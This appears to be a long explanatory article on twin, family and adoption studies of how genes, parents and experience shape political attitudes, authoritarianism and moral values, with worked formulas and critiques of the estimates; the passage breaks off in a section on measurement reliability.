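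Alford and colleagues suggested that genes affect political attitudes indirectly, through personality, so that people who are open to new experiences, for instance, become more liberal. The study that followed adolescent twins into adulthood is evidence against a simple version of this, because changes in the twins' openness between adolescence and young adulthood were unrelated to changes in their political values over the same years. Openness and liberal views are correlated, but the correlation seems to be in place by adolescence, and a common source could explain it without either causing the other.

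### Adding parents, siblings and spouses

Twins alone cannot show whether C comes from parents or from something else that twins have in common. Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues, in *Not by Twins Alone* (2010), returned to the Virginia data and added the twins' parents, spouses, children and other siblings. About 3,900 twins over 50 had also answered the questions again two years later, which let the researchers estimate how much people's answers change from one survey to the next.

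Spouses turned out to be remarkably alike in politics. Their scores on the liberal-conservative index correlated at 0.65, compared with 0.23 for height and almost zero for extraversion. On most attitudes couples did not grow more alike over the years, which suggests that people choose partners who already agree with them. This assortative mating inflates C, as it does for religion. Suppose all of the spouses' resemblance comes from their choice of partner and the home has no effect at all. Genes alone then account for the identical-twin correlation of 0.65, and the expected fraternal correlation is

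½ × 0.65 × (1 + 0.65 × 0.65) = 0.46

where the second term in the brackets is the genetic resemblance between the parents. The observed fraternal correlation was 0.43, so the lasting effect of the home on overall ideology could be zero. In their 2005 paper, Alford and colleagues tried a different correction, adjusting for how far the twins' parents agreed, and C fell from 0.22 to 0.11. Only 304 pairs had parents who had both answered, however, and the margin of error on that 0.11 is about 0.3 either way.

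The correction makes little difference for party affiliation, because its size depends on how heritable the trait is, and party affiliation is only slightly heritable. Even if spouses correlated at 0.80 on party, A would rise only from 0.14 to about 0.16, and C would still be about 0.39. On abortion, where spouses correlated at 0.63, C would fall from 0.39 to about 0.35. The evidence that the home affects party affiliation and views on abortion is therefore much more secure than the evidence that it affects ideology in general.

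The family model divides the variance into more parts than the ACE model does. It separates non-genetic transmission, the effect of parents' own views by a route other than genes, from the effects of other surroundings that siblings share and any extra surroundings that only twins share. It also has a separate share for passive gene-environment correlation, which the table lists as "genes and home pushing together".

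| Share of variance | Ideology, men | Ideology, women | Party, men | Party, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Non-genetic transmission from parents | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Other surroundings siblings share | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Extra surroundings twins share | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Genes and home pushing together | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
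| Individual experience | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Change between the two surveys | 0.38 | 0.34 | not measured | not measured |

The three kinds of shared surroundings together account for 0.38 of the variation in party among men and 0.44 among women, close to the 0.41 from twins alone. Roughly half of that comes from the parents' own party. These shares imply that parents whose combined influence is one standard deviation toward the Republicans shift a son's party by about 0.40 standard deviations and a daughter's by about 0.47. The corresponding shifts in ideology are 0.09 for a son and 0.30 for a daughter.

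Not all of these estimates are statistically significant, and some are hard to believe. The model attributes only about 1 percent of the variance in ideology to individual experience, which implies that events such as war, divorce or conversion have almost no lasting effect. The estimate is so low because an identical twin's score predicts a person's ideology about as well as that person's own score from two years earlier. The model therefore assigns almost all the differences between identical twins to the last row. Hatemi and colleagues treat that row as measurement error, but it would also include real changes of mind during those two years. The retest also covered only people over 50, and younger adults' views may be less stable.

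The heritability estimates for single issues also call for caution. The paper reports that they generally lie between 0.3 and 0.7, higher than in the twin-only studies. But several of the highest come with a negative value for the joint effect of genes and home, as with men's attitudes to X-rated movies, where heritability is 0.69 and the joint effect is −0.26. A negative value means that people's surroundings tend to push against their genes. This may be true of some families, but a model that overestimated the genetic share could also produce a negative value to balance the total. Heritability for attitudes to unmarried couples living together is 0.84 for women and 0.40 for men, and such a large difference between brothers and sisters suggests that the model doesn't separate its components well. The model also omits any effect of age, although the sample ranged from 18 to 84.

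The family data help test two assumptions behind the twin formulas. Fraternal twins, ordinary siblings, and parents and children were about equally alike, and about half as alike as identical twins. Political attitudes therefore show little sign of the gene combinations that lower estimates of C in studies of personality. The researchers also checked whether twins have unusually similar surroundings by comparing fraternal twins with ordinary siblings, who share the same proportion of genes. The additional effect of twins' surroundings was significant in only six of 56 tests. This check is indirect, because identical twins might receive special treatment that fraternal twins do not.

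The age studies are more persuasive on whether identical twins' politics are more alike because their parents treat them more alike. Parents have the most opportunity to do so in childhood, when they choose the twins' clothes and bedrooms, yet identical twins' politics were no more alike than fraternal twins' until after they left home. If similar treatment were the cause, it would have to take effect years later, only after it had stopped. Identical twins could also influence each other more as adults because they keep in closer touch, but Alford and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which twins in frequent contact were, if anything, slightly less alike in their attitudes.

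### What changes adults' politics

A value that is heritable at 30 can still change by 40. Ksiazkiewicz, Klemmensen and colleagues (*Sources of Stability in Social and Economic Ideological Orientations*) followed Danish and American twins for three to four years and found that both genes and individual experience contributed to the stability of people's social ideology. Rasmussen, Weinschenk and colleagues (2024, *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes*) surveyed Danish twins three times over ten years. Their abstract gives the sample as 2,471, which Dolan (2024, *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology*) takes to mean pairs.

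The twins were born between 1970 and 1989 and answered surveys in 2009, 2012 and 2019. The researchers scored social ideology from questions about topics such as crime, homosexuality and national customs, and economic ideology from questions about taxes, income inequality and social reforms. They then analyzed separately what explained people's initial ideology and what explained how much it changed.

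Genes helped explain the twins' initial views, but the researchers found no evidence that genes affected how those views changed. Changes in social ideology came mainly from the shared environment. When one twin became more conservative about national customs, the other tended to do so too, and fraternal twins moved together about as much as identical twins did. Both shared and individual experiences contributed to changes in economic ideology. Dolan gives unemployment as an example of an event that might happen to only one twin.

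This can be reconciled with the studies in which genetic influence appears in early adulthood. The Danish twins were between about 20 and nearly 40 at the first survey, so most would already have passed the age at which the gap between identical and fraternal twins opened in the American data. Any genetic differences that emerged when they left home would already be part of their starting points.

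For the same reason, shared environment in this study can hardly mean being raised under one roof. The researchers mention socialization and peer groups as possible influences. Adult twins may also live in the same region, work in similar jobs and talk to each other about the news. An event that changed rural people's attitudes more than city people's would increase C, the estimate of shared environment, because twins often live in the same kind of place. Parents can still influence their grown children, but the design cannot separate their influence from that of a neighborhood or a twin.

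The finding that genes do not affect change is also less certain than the finding that they affect the starting points. Measuring change means subtracting one imperfect score from another, which leaves the errors of both in the result, so modest genetic effects on change are easy to miss. The researchers call for similar studies outside Denmark, whose population is fairly homogeneous, to find out whether the pattern is general.

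## Parents and adopted children as adults

The Virginia family model estimated parents' influence from relatives who mostly shared both genes and homes. Adopted children allow a more direct test because they inherit no genes from the parents who raise them. They need to be tested as adults, since the home's influence on political attitudes weakens once children leave it. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes in Adoptive and Biological Families* (Willoughby, Giannelis and colleagues, 2021) compared 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were more than 30 years old.

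The families come from the Sibling Interaction and Behavior Study, a Minnesota project that found them between 1998 and 2003 through state birth records and adoption agency files. *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) describes the same group in more detail. The children were about 15 when they joined and about 32 when they answered the political questions, by which time their parents were about 64. The paper uses data on 293 biological children and 326 adoptees, of whom 248 were born in South Korea and 78 had European ancestry.

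Parents and children filled in the same questionnaires. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Research in Psychological Science* lists the seven attitudes as political orientation, authoritarianism, egalitarianism, retribution, religiousness, social liberalism and economic liberalism. Political orientation was a single question with five answers, from extremely conservative to extremely liberal. The other scales had several items each. For example, participants said whether obedience is among the most important virtues a child can learn (authoritarianism), whether the country would have fewer problems if wealth were more equal (egalitarianism), and whether marijuana should be legal (social liberalism). For religiousness, the researchers used the nine questions Koenig and colleagues had written for the Minnesota twins.

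### Two routes and one

Parents and their grown children resembled each other strongly in both kinds of family. To see what can be learned from that, write p for the correlation that arises because a parent's own attitude, or something in the home that goes with it, influences the child. A biological child also gets half of the parent's genes, so, roughly,

biological families: r = ½A + p

adoptive families: r = p

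Doubling the gap between children's correlations with biological and adoptive parents gives the heritability, much as it does with identical and fraternal twins. In the same Minnesota project, grown children's IQ scores correlated at 0.42 with those of their biological parents and at 0.10 with those of adoptive parents, according to Why Evolution Is True's *The heritability of IQ from an adoption study* (2021). Doubling the gap gives a heritability of 0.64, which is too high if couples tend to have similar IQs. At these correlations, a mother who scores 15 points above average can expect an adopted child to score about a point and a half above average and a biological child about six points above.

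Willoughby and colleagues fitted a fuller model to the attitudes, one that estimates genetic and non-genetic transmission from each parent and allows for passive gene-environment correlation. For most of the seven attitudes, they found significant evidence of both kinds of transmission from both parents. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, and parental environment effects were largest for political orientation and egalitarianism.

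The result for religiousness matches the Minnesota twins, whose answers to the same nine questions gave a heritability of 0.44 at age 33. The result for political orientation also fits the twin evidence if placing oneself between conservative and liberal is more like stating a party affiliation than giving an opinion about marijuana, since the home's influence in Virginia was clearest for party affiliation. That doesn't explain the result for egalitarianism, which is a matter of opinions about wealth and opportunity. It also doesn't explain why social liberalism is among the more genetic attitudes, when the home influenced the Virginia twins' views on abortion and gay rights more than genes did.

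Edwards and colleagues offer one possible source of the genetic effect on social liberalism. They found that the sibling with the higher IQ in adolescence was, on average, more socially liberal and less authoritarian at about 32, even after controlling for education and income. A score computed from DNA predicted the same two attitudes within biological families. Each child receives a random half of each parent's genes, so the difference between the child's score and the parents' average cannot reflect how the parents raised the child. Some of the genes that influence social liberalism may therefore also influence test scores, though these results don't establish how much of the heritability they account for.

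The ranking of the attitudes should not carry much weight, because the scales overlap heavily. Edwards and colleagues found that political orientation correlated at 0.73 with egalitarianism, one of the attitudes ranked close to it, but also at 0.67 with social liberalism, which ranked further away. Political orientation was also measured with a single question, which is noisier than a full scale, so parents' influence on it may be larger than it appears.

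### Why twin studies can make the same effect look small

Suppose, to take an invented figure, that grown adoptees correlate at 0.20 with one adoptive parent on some political attitude. An adoptee whose father is one standard deviation more conservative than average will then be, on average, 0.20 standard deviations more conservative than other adoptees, even though the parent's attitude accounts for only 4 percent of the variance among the children (0.20 squared). Genes with a heritability of 0.40 would produce a correlation of no more than 0.20 between a biological child and a parent, since the child inherits only half of the parent's genes and those genes have to affect the attitude in both of them.

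Most homes have two parents. If m is the correlation between spouses' attitudes, the two parents' attitudes together account for

2r² / (1 + m)

of the variance. With r at 0.20, that is 0.08 if the spouses' views are unrelated, and 0.05 if they are as alike as the couples in Virginia, who correlated at 0.65. If this were all that C contained, a twin study would need roughly 12,000 pairs of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of telling a C of 0.05 from zero. About 195 adopted children and their parents would be enough to detect the correlation of 0.20 itself.

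This standard explanation is right as far as it goes, but it proves a little too much, because it leaves out the variance from passive gene-environment correlation, which the twin formulas also count as C. When spouses' views are unrelated, that variance comes to

2Ar / (1 − r)

where dividing by 1 − r allows for the fact that the parents also grew up with parents of their own. With A at 0.40 and r at 0.20, this is 0.20. Adding the 0.08 gives a C of 0.28, and a twin study of moderate size would notice that.

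On average, twin studies do find that the shared environment has some effect on political attitudes. Edwards and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 12,000 twin pairs that put the shared environment (C) at 0.18, genes at 0.40 and the rest at 0.42. By the formulas above, a C of 0.18 corresponds to an adoptive parent-child correlation of about 0.15, so twin and adoption studies give fairly similar results for political attitudes in general. The belief that the home people grow up in has no lasting effect on them comes largely from studies of other traits, such as personality. *Personality resemblance in adoptive families* reports that in the 300 families of the Texas Adoption Project, the median correlations between family members' personalities were under 0.10, and biological relatives were hardly more alike than adoptive ones.

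The main conflict between the twin and adoption evidence is over general ideology. After correction for the similarity between the twins' parents, the Virginia data left little or no variance to attribute to the home, while adoptees in Minnesota clearly resembled their adoptive parents in political orientation. Sex differences may explain part of the conflict. The Virginia family model attributed 9 percent of the variance in women's ideology to non-genetic transmission, but only 1 percent of the variance in men's. With spouses correlating at 0.65, reversing the first formula gives an expected correlation with each parent of about 0.27 for an adopted daughter and about 0.09 for an adopted son. Women made up 63 percent of the sample in the paper by Edwards and colleagues, so the Virginia model would roughly predict a plain effect of the parents for most of that sample.

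The correction for spouses also assumes that people choose partners only for their views. If they instead choose partners from the same town or church, who happen to share their views, then spouses are less genetically similar than the correction assumes, and it removes too much of C.

### Swedish children with two sets of parents

The Minnesota researchers compared adoptees with other people's biological children. Swedish registers allow a tighter comparison because they often identify an adoptee's birth parents as well as the adoptive ones, and political scientists have linked these registers to official records of what people did. In the general population, parents and children strongly resemble each other in whether they vote. The Journal of Politics Blog's *Like parent, like child* describes a study of more than four million Swedish parent-child pairs, in which having parents who voted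 in earlier elections raised a person's chance of voting by 23 percentage points. In *Pre-birth Factors, Post-birth Factors, and Voting*, Cesarini, Johannesson and Oskarsson (2014) used adoptees to estimate how much birth parents and the parents who raise the child each contribute to this kind of resemblance, and found that the two contributed about equally.

Oskarsson, Dawes and Lindgren (2017), in *It Runs in the Family*, did the same for running for office. They studied 10,141 adoptees born between 1960 and 1980 and nearly two million people of the same ages who grew up with their biological parents, using the candidate lists from all ten Swedish general elections from 1982 to 2014. More than 80 percent of the candidates were running for municipal councils, so the study is mostly about local volunteers. The table shows how many percentage points more likely a person was to have ever been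 a candidate if a parent had been one.

| Parent who ran | Children raised by biological parents | Adoptees, birth parent ran | Adoptees, adoptive parent ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either parent | 5.4 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Father | 5.3 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Mother | 6.3 | 1.4 (not significant) | 5.9 |

If adoptees and other children respond to their parents in the same way, the two columns for adoptees should add up to the column for everyone else. For either parent they add up to 6.9 points, against 5.4, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The effects are also large relative to the baseline, since only 2.3 percent of the children raised by biological parents and 3.3 percent of the adoptees ever ran.

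These results show that shares of variance can be misleading for rare behavior. Having an adoptive mother who has been a candidate raises a child's chance of running from about 3 percent to about 9 percent, but by a rough calculation from the published figures, this explains only about 0.4 percent of the variance in who runs. Most children of candidates never run, and most candidates don't have a parent who ran.

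Given the study's margins of error, chance could account for the differences between fathers and mothers in the table, where fathers seem to pass on their candidacy mainly through genes and mothers mainly through upbringing. The researchers treated this pattern as meaningful. They also found especially strong transmission from adoptive mothers to daughters, which they interpreted as daughters following a role model. But when they included both parents in the same analysis, which they could do for about half of the adoptees, the effects were nearly the same, at 2.8 points for adoptive fathers and 3.4 for adoptive mothers. The figure for birth parents is based on only about 370 mothers and fathers who had ever been candidates, so an effect of 3.5 points comes to roughly a dozen extra candidates among their children.

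Oskarsson and colleagues were better able to identify what does not explain parents' influence than what does. Swedish men used to take reasoning tests and be interviewed by a psychologist before military service. Men who did better were more likely to run for office, but accounting for their scores did not reduce the influence of birth parents. The child's education did not explain the influence of adoptive parents either.

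Parents can make their children more likely to run for office without passing on any values. Swedish parties choose the candidates on their local lists, and a mother on the council knows the people who choose them. She may have taught her daughter that public service matters, or only told her when the party needed candidates. Voting depends less on contacts, so the turnout results are better evidence that parents teach something lasting, if only a sense that one ought to vote.

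### Which way the design could mislead

If agencies match children to homes on anything related to politics, selective placement will make the home look more influential than it is, and genes less. The bias grows as the match gets closer. Suppose an adoptive parent's attitude correlates at 0.20 with each birth parent's attitude, which would be surprisingly high if the agency never asked about politics. With a heritability of 0.40, this would create a correlation of 0.40 × 0.20, or 0.08, between adoptive parent and child. If the home had no effect, the correlation with each birth parent would have to be 0.50 to produce a correlation of 0.20 between adoptive parent and child.

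In Minnesota such matching seems unlikely for most of the sample, because families adopting from South Korea had little information about the children to base a preference on. Edwards and colleagues report that adoptees' DNA-based scores did not correlate significantly with those of their adoptive parents. No family characteristics predicted the Korean adoptees' scores either, though some did among the much smaller number of European adoptees. The scores concern education and cognitive ability, so they would miss matching on other traits, such as religion. If a Catholic agency placed the babies of Catholic mothers in Catholic homes, this would inflate the estimated effect of the home on religiousness but might barely show up in the scores.

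Swedish social workers had guidelines on matching children to parents with similar physical and cognitive traits, and some matching probably persisted after the guidelines changed. Since the registers include the birth parents, Oskarsson and colleagues could control for whether those parents had run for office, which removes the most direct form of bias from matching. Their results also held when they adjusted for many other characteristics of the parents, and when they excluded children whose birth and adoptive parents lived in the same county.

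The months before placement bias the Swedish results differently. Most of the children moved to their new homes between three and twelve months of age, and some had lived with the birth mother until then. Any lasting influence from those months counts toward the birth parents' effect, which makes genes look more important than they are. The Minnesota adoptees had all joined their families before they turned two.

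If screening leaves adoptive parents with less varied attitudes, it lowers the correlation between their attitudes and their children's, making the home's influence look smaller. Cutting the variance of the parents' attitudes by 18 percent, the estimate for socioeconomic status mentioned earlier, would lower a correlation of 0.20 only to about 0.18. Cutting the variance by half would lower the correlation to 0.14. Biological parents face no such screening, so the gap between the two kinds of family would widen and the heritability estimate would be too high. Screening affects the slope less than the correlation. If each extra point on the father's scale adds a fifth of a point to the child's, it does so whether fathers are spread over the whole scale or bunched in the middle, provided the effect is the same at every point.

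Screening adoptive parents does not necessarily reduce variation in every trait. In the Swedish data, 6.8 percent of adoptive fathers had been candidates, compared with 5.1 percent of fathers in other families. Because both figures are far below one half, the higher one means about 30 percent more variance in candidacy among adoptive fathers.

Adoptive families may also differ from other families in ways unrelated to who adopts. Oskarsson and colleagues point out that adopted children may feel less close to their parents, particularly if they look very different from them, and that closeness helps parents pass on their politics. Three quarters of the Minnesota adoptees were born in Korea and grew up with parents of European descent. If closeness matters, the results understate how much parents influence their biological children. The Swedish sums are mildly reassuring, because much weaker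 parental influence on adoptees would have made the two columns add up to less than the column for other children, and they add up to slightly more.

The date of the questionnaires is a more awkward problem. The Minnesota parents and their children both reported their political attitudes at the third follow-up, when the parents were in their sixties and the children in their thirties. A grown daughter may have changed her mother's mind about marijuana, and the model would count the resulting agreement as the mother's influence on the daughter. Parents and children who still live near each other may also read the same local news and attend the same church. These possibilities would make the parents look more influential than they were. The timing matters less for candidacy, because many of the parents ran for office before their children were old enough to, although a child's campaign could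 still have led a parent to run.

"Non-genetic transmission" is also a broad label. A conservative couple in a conservative town will probably raise a more conservative child than a liberal couple in Minneapolis, and adoption studies alone cannot separate the effect of the couple's teaching from the effect of the town. Most parents choose where to live, so one could fairly count the town as part of their influence, but it isn't the same as what they teach at home.

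Dropout may also affect the results. People who left the Minnesota project were similar in background and ability to those who stayed, but men left more often, which raised the share of women from 54 to 63 percent. Nobody tested whether children who had quarreled with their parents were less willing to answer a questionnaire about the family's views. If they were, the remaining families would agree more than adoptive families usually do.

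Small samples make all these estimates less certain but do not generally bias them upward or downward. With 250 adoptive pairs, the 95 percent interval around a correlation of 0.20 runs from about 0.08 to 0.32. That is precise enough to show that parents have some influence, but not that they influence egalitarianism more than authoritarianism. The largest estimates are probably biased upward, because researchers who estimate seven effects and single out the largest tend to pick ones that chance has inflated. The effect of parents on political orientation would therefore probably be somewhat smaller in a new sample of adoptees.

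## Moral values and authoritarianism in twin families

Adoptive families with grown children are scarce, and agencies choose the parents. To measure parents' influence in ordinary families, researchers can instead add the twins' parents, siblings or spouses to a twin study, as the Virginia study did for political attitudes. Researchers using this extended twin-family design have found fairly clear evidence that parents pass on authoritarianism through more than their genes. There is much less evidence on moral values such as kindness, fairness and loyalty, and researchers disagree about whether the best-known questionnaire detects any genetic influence on them.

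### What the extra relatives add

A twin study's two correlations cannot separate every source of resemblance, so researchers have to assume that some are zero. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, a critical essay from The Infinitesimal, lists the terms that the classic formulas treat as zero, including interactions between genes and the extra genetic similarity of siblings whose parents resemble each other. Ignoring the parents' resemblance makes the estimate of shared environment (C) too large, and ignoring gene interactions makes it too small.

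Suppose that genes account for half of the variance in attitudes to gambling, the home for none of it, and spouses' attitudes correlate at 0.40. By the calculation used earlier for the Virginia couples, the fraternal correlation is

½ × 0.50 × (1 + 0.40 × 0.50) = 0.30

instead of the 0.25 expected if people chose their partners at random. Identical twins stay at 0.50, so the twin formulas give an A of 0.40 and a C of 0.10, although the home does nothing.

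Suppose that the home accounts for 0.10 of the variance in attitudes to the monarchy, genes whose effects add up account for 0.30, and interactions between the two copies of a gene (dominance) account for 0.20. Identical twins share all of this, so they correlate at 0.60. Fraternal twins share the home, half of the additive effects and a quarter of the dominance effects, so they correlate at 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.30. The formulas then give an A of 0.60 and a C of zero, which misses the real effect of the home. If the 0.20 came instead from interactions between different genes (epistasis), which fraternal twins hardly ever share, C would be −0.10.

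Both processes can affect the same attitude, and data from twins alone can't show which is at work. Parents' answers show how alike the spouses are and help detect the effects of gene combinations. A parent passes on only one copy of each gene, never a pair, so these combinations make siblings more alike without making children more like their parents. Data from ordinary siblings, as in the Virginia study, show how much of the twins' similarity comes from being twins.

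When parents and children are more alike than additive genetic effects can explain, researchers attribute the excess to non-genetic transmission. If parents pass on an attitude both genetically and non-genetically, the two influences are correlated, which is called passive gene-environment correlation. This correlation increases the variance in children's attitudes, and the family model includes the increase as a separate share of the total.

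### Authoritarianism in 1,440 German families

Christian Kandler, Jana Instinske and Edward Bell applied this design to two attitudes in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*. Right-wing authoritarianism is support for obedience, convention and strong authority. One item was "The real keys to the 'good life' are obedience, discipline, and virtue." Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups ranking above others. One item was "If some groups kept to themselves, we would have fewer problems." Participants rated their agreement with four items for each attitude on a five-point scale.

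The families belong to TwinLife, a German panel whose organizers drew twins at random from population registers. This avoids the Minnesota problem of twins volunteering because they are alike. Between 2018 and 2020, 1,198 complete twin pairs answered the questions, along with 435 of their siblings, 1,173 mothers and 843 fathers. The twins were about 15, 21 or 27 years old.

The table gives the shares of variance after correction for measurement error. Kandler and colleagues report the first two rows, and the other figures are rough calculations from their results.

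| Share of variance | Authoritarianism | Social dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Individual experience | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Genes and home pushing together | 0.17 | negligible |
| Non-genetic transmission from parents | about 0.04 | negligible |
| Genes, plus surroundings only twins share | about 0.65 | about 0.63 |

The figure of 0.04 comes from the formula used earlier for adoptive families, in which passive gene-environment correlation adds 2Ar / (1 − r) to the variance, where r is the correlation an adopted child would have with one parent. Setting this equal to 0.17 and solving for r gives

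r = 0.17 / (2A + 0.17)

If additive genes account for 0.30 to 0.50 of the variance, r lies between 0.22 and 0.15. Spouses in an earlier German study correlated at 0.45 on authoritarianism. With that figure, the parents' own attitudes account for 0.03 to 0.07 of the variance among their children. The last row shows what remains. Kandler and colleagues also found that total genetic influence was about the same for both attitudes, and so was the influence of surroundings that only twins share, which fits the two similar remainders.

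A parent one standard deviation above average in authoritarianism would therefore raise even an adopted child's authoritarianism by about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations, close to the 0.15 implied by the meta-analysis of political attitudes. *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently than dominance preferences* (Petrova, 2026), a news report on the study, overstates the effect when it says household upbringing heavily influences the desire for conformity. The 0.17 would be zero if parents influenced their children only through genes, but it would also be zero if the attitude were not heritable, so it can't be credited to upbringing alone.

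Kandler and colleagues suggest that parents pass on authoritarianism but not social dominance because obedience and tradition are about how a household runs, while a belief that some groups should rank above others matters mostly outside the home. People may also choose partners for their views on obedience and tradition, or for their religion, which is associated with authoritarianism. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

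### How secure the difference is

The contrast between the two attitudes appeared under all three ways of scoring the answers, which is reassuring because the scales are poor. Their internal consistency, which measures how well the items agree with one another from 0 to 1, was 0.59 for authoritarianism and 0.50 for social dominance. Because the scales are so short, correcting for error relies heavily on a statistical model. The corrected family models fit well by one of the two measures the researchers used, but scored 0.88 and 0.84 on the other, below the usual standard of 0.90 for adequate fit.

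Other samples also suggest that the home matters more for authoritarianism. In *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* (2024), Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues studied 708 complete pairs of Norwegian twins with an average age of 65. The model that best fitted their data included an effect of the shared environment on authoritarianism, but none on social dominance or on anxiety and avoidance in close relationships. If that effect came from the childhood home, it lasted more than 40 years.

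Some of the difference in C between authoritarianism and social dominance may be an artifact, though, because the Norwegian study had only twins. If genetic effects are additive, ignoring the resemblance between spouses inflates C by about the spouse correlation times the square of the heritability. For authoritarianism, with a spouse correlation of 0.45 and a heritability of 0.50, that is 0.11. For social dominance, with 0.42 and 0.30, it is 0.04. Twin studies would therefore show some difference in C between the two attitudes even if parents influenced neither. Twin studies generally put the heritability of authoritarianism between 0.30 and 0.50 and C between 0.10 and 0.30. One of them, *Authoritarianism revisited*, by McCourt, Bouchard and colleagues, compared 39 identical and 38 fraternal pairs raised apart with more than 800 pairs raised together.

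The earlier German study shows why parents' own answers are useful. In that sample, identical twins correlated at 0.66 on social dominance after correction for error, and fraternal twins at 0.62, which gives a shared influence (C) of 0.58. When the researchers added the parents' answers, this influence was mostly specific to the twins' generation, which points to friends and schools rather than to parents teaching their children to rank groups. The same correlations give a heritability of 0.08, whereas the new study found that genes matter about equally for both attitudes, so estimates for social dominance are unstable.

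In Norway, right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance orientation appear to have much the same genetic sources. Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024), in *The genetic underpinnings of right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance orientation*, estimated a genetic correlation of 0.78 between them among 1,987 twins, meaning that the genetic influences on one account for about 60 percent of the genetic variance in the other. The differences between a strict traditionalist and someone who wants his own group to dominate may therefore come largely from experience, including the home.

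The evidence for gene combinations is weaker. The family model cannot estimate the effects of gene combinations, parents, surroundings shared by all siblings and surroundings shared only by twins all at once. Kandler and colleagues therefore fitted versions with one of these set to zero and compared them using the Akaike Information Criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalizes complexity. For authoritarianism, the best version with gene combinations scored better than the version with sibling surroundings by 1 to 2.3 points, depending on the scoring. A gap of about 2 is usually too small to choose between models. The published results include an effect of gene combinations on authoritarianism, but a sibling effect would explain the data almost as well.

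### What parents do

The family model doesn't show what authoritarian parents do to pass the attitude on. Zapko-Willmes, Riemann and Kandler (2018) asked German twins how they remembered being raised. Within a pair, the twin who remembered their parents as more demanding was also, on average, more authoritarian. Parents' warmth and responsiveness were also related to authoritarianism, but that link seemed to reflect the twins' genes.

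This effect would count toward E, like the father's Bible readings in the earlier example, because it makes children of one home differ. But the attitude may have shaped the memories, since an authoritarian adult may remember discipline more readily or approve of it more. Or the twin who was already more rebellious may have provoked stricter treatment, though stricter treatment should then go with less authoritarianism.

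More educated people are less authoritarian. *The relationship between educational attainment and Right-Wing Authoritarianism*, a study of 1,264 Norwegian twins, attributes 47 percent of this association to environmental influences the twins shared and 25 percent to genes. The remaining 28 percent could be an effect of education itself. Homes that keep children in school longer thus seem to make them less authoritarian too, even if the parents never discuss obedience. However, the 47 percent may be too high because educated people tend to marry each other.

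### A twin effect that grows with age

Before the analysis, Kandler and colleagues registered predictions that passive gene-environment correlation would shrink between ages 15 and 27, as young people left home, and that genetic influence would grow, as it does for conservatism once twins live apart. Neither change was statistically significant. For authoritarianism, the share of variation due to surroundings that only twins have in common did increase. It was negligible at 15 and significant in both adult groups, and the increase was significant with all three scoring methods (p ≤ 0.015).

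Their explanation is that twins start to discuss politics with each other and with mutual friends when they reach voting age. The lasting influence of the shared environment would then come partly from siblings and friends. Ordinary siblings did not show this lasting influence, although they were on average the same age as the twins or only a little older.

If talking to each other makes twins agree, the genetic estimates may be too high, because identical twins may talk more than fraternal twins do. But the 1986 study found that twins in frequent contact were no more alike in their attitudes than other twins, which makes this explanation less plausible.

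The age comparison has other weaknesses. The oldest group contained only 110 complete fraternal pairs, so the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.40 runs from about 0.23 to 0.55. Each person answered only once, so the researchers can't separate the effects of growing older from those of having been born earlier. The conclusions also depended on the model. The preprint of *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* reported that, for authoritarianism, additive genetic influence and passive gene-environment correlation both declined with age, while the effects of gene combinations grew. In the published version, Kandler and colleagues left gene combinations out of the age comparison because they couldn't reliably separate those effects from additive ones with their data, and the declines were no longer significant.

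### Basic values and moral foundations

Authoritarianism is a political attitude with moral content. Psychologists who study values more broadly often use Shalom Schwartz's theory, which treats values as abstract goals, such as security, tradition, achievement or the welfare of others, and groups them into four higher-order values. In *Beyond culture and the family*, Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020) reviewed all the twin studies of human values published up to then. They point out that there is little research on where values come from compared with research on values themselves.

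According to a second approach, moral foundations theory, moral judgments rest on at least five separate foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its supporters call care and fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding" because they hold groups together. They expect each foundation to be heritable, which is easy to test with twins.

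Schwartz's basic values and moral foundations partly measure the same things. *Basic value orientations and moral foundations* (2021) compared them using self-ratings or ratings by acquaintances for 924 people, and a twin analysis of 555 pairs. Schwartz's conservation values, which include tradition and security, overlapped with the binding foundations, and many of the same genes seemed to influence both. Concern for others and the individualizing foundations overlapped less as measures but also shared some genetic influences. Research on conservatism and authoritarianism therefore provides some evidence about tradition, loyalty and obedience, but much less about kindness and fairness.

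Kevin Smith, John Alford and colleagues tested moral foundations theory on twins in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017) and found little sign that the foundations were heritable or that people's scores were stable over time. Jonathan Haidt, the theory's best-known advocate, replied on the website of his book *The Righteous Mind* that the test had a major flaw because the researchers had improvised a very short measure around 2008, then switched to a better one around 2010. He argued that the results therefore provided little evidence about heritability and none about stability.

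Zakharin and Bates (2022), in *Testing heritability of moral foundations*, made a similar criticism of the ten-item and twenty-item questionnaires and ran two new twin studies with 2,020 participants in total. Their model estimates what the questions about a moral concern have in common, then divides the variance of that common part into A, C and E. This keeps out most of the noise in the answers to any single question. They found significant heritability for two broad moral factors in their first study, and they describe the support for the heritability of the five foundations as strong.

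### How measurement error could produce the disagreement

Ten items spread over five foundations make two items each, and twenty make four. Reliability is the share of the variance in a score that isn't noise, and it rises with the number of items, k. If r is the average correlation between two items, then

reliability = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

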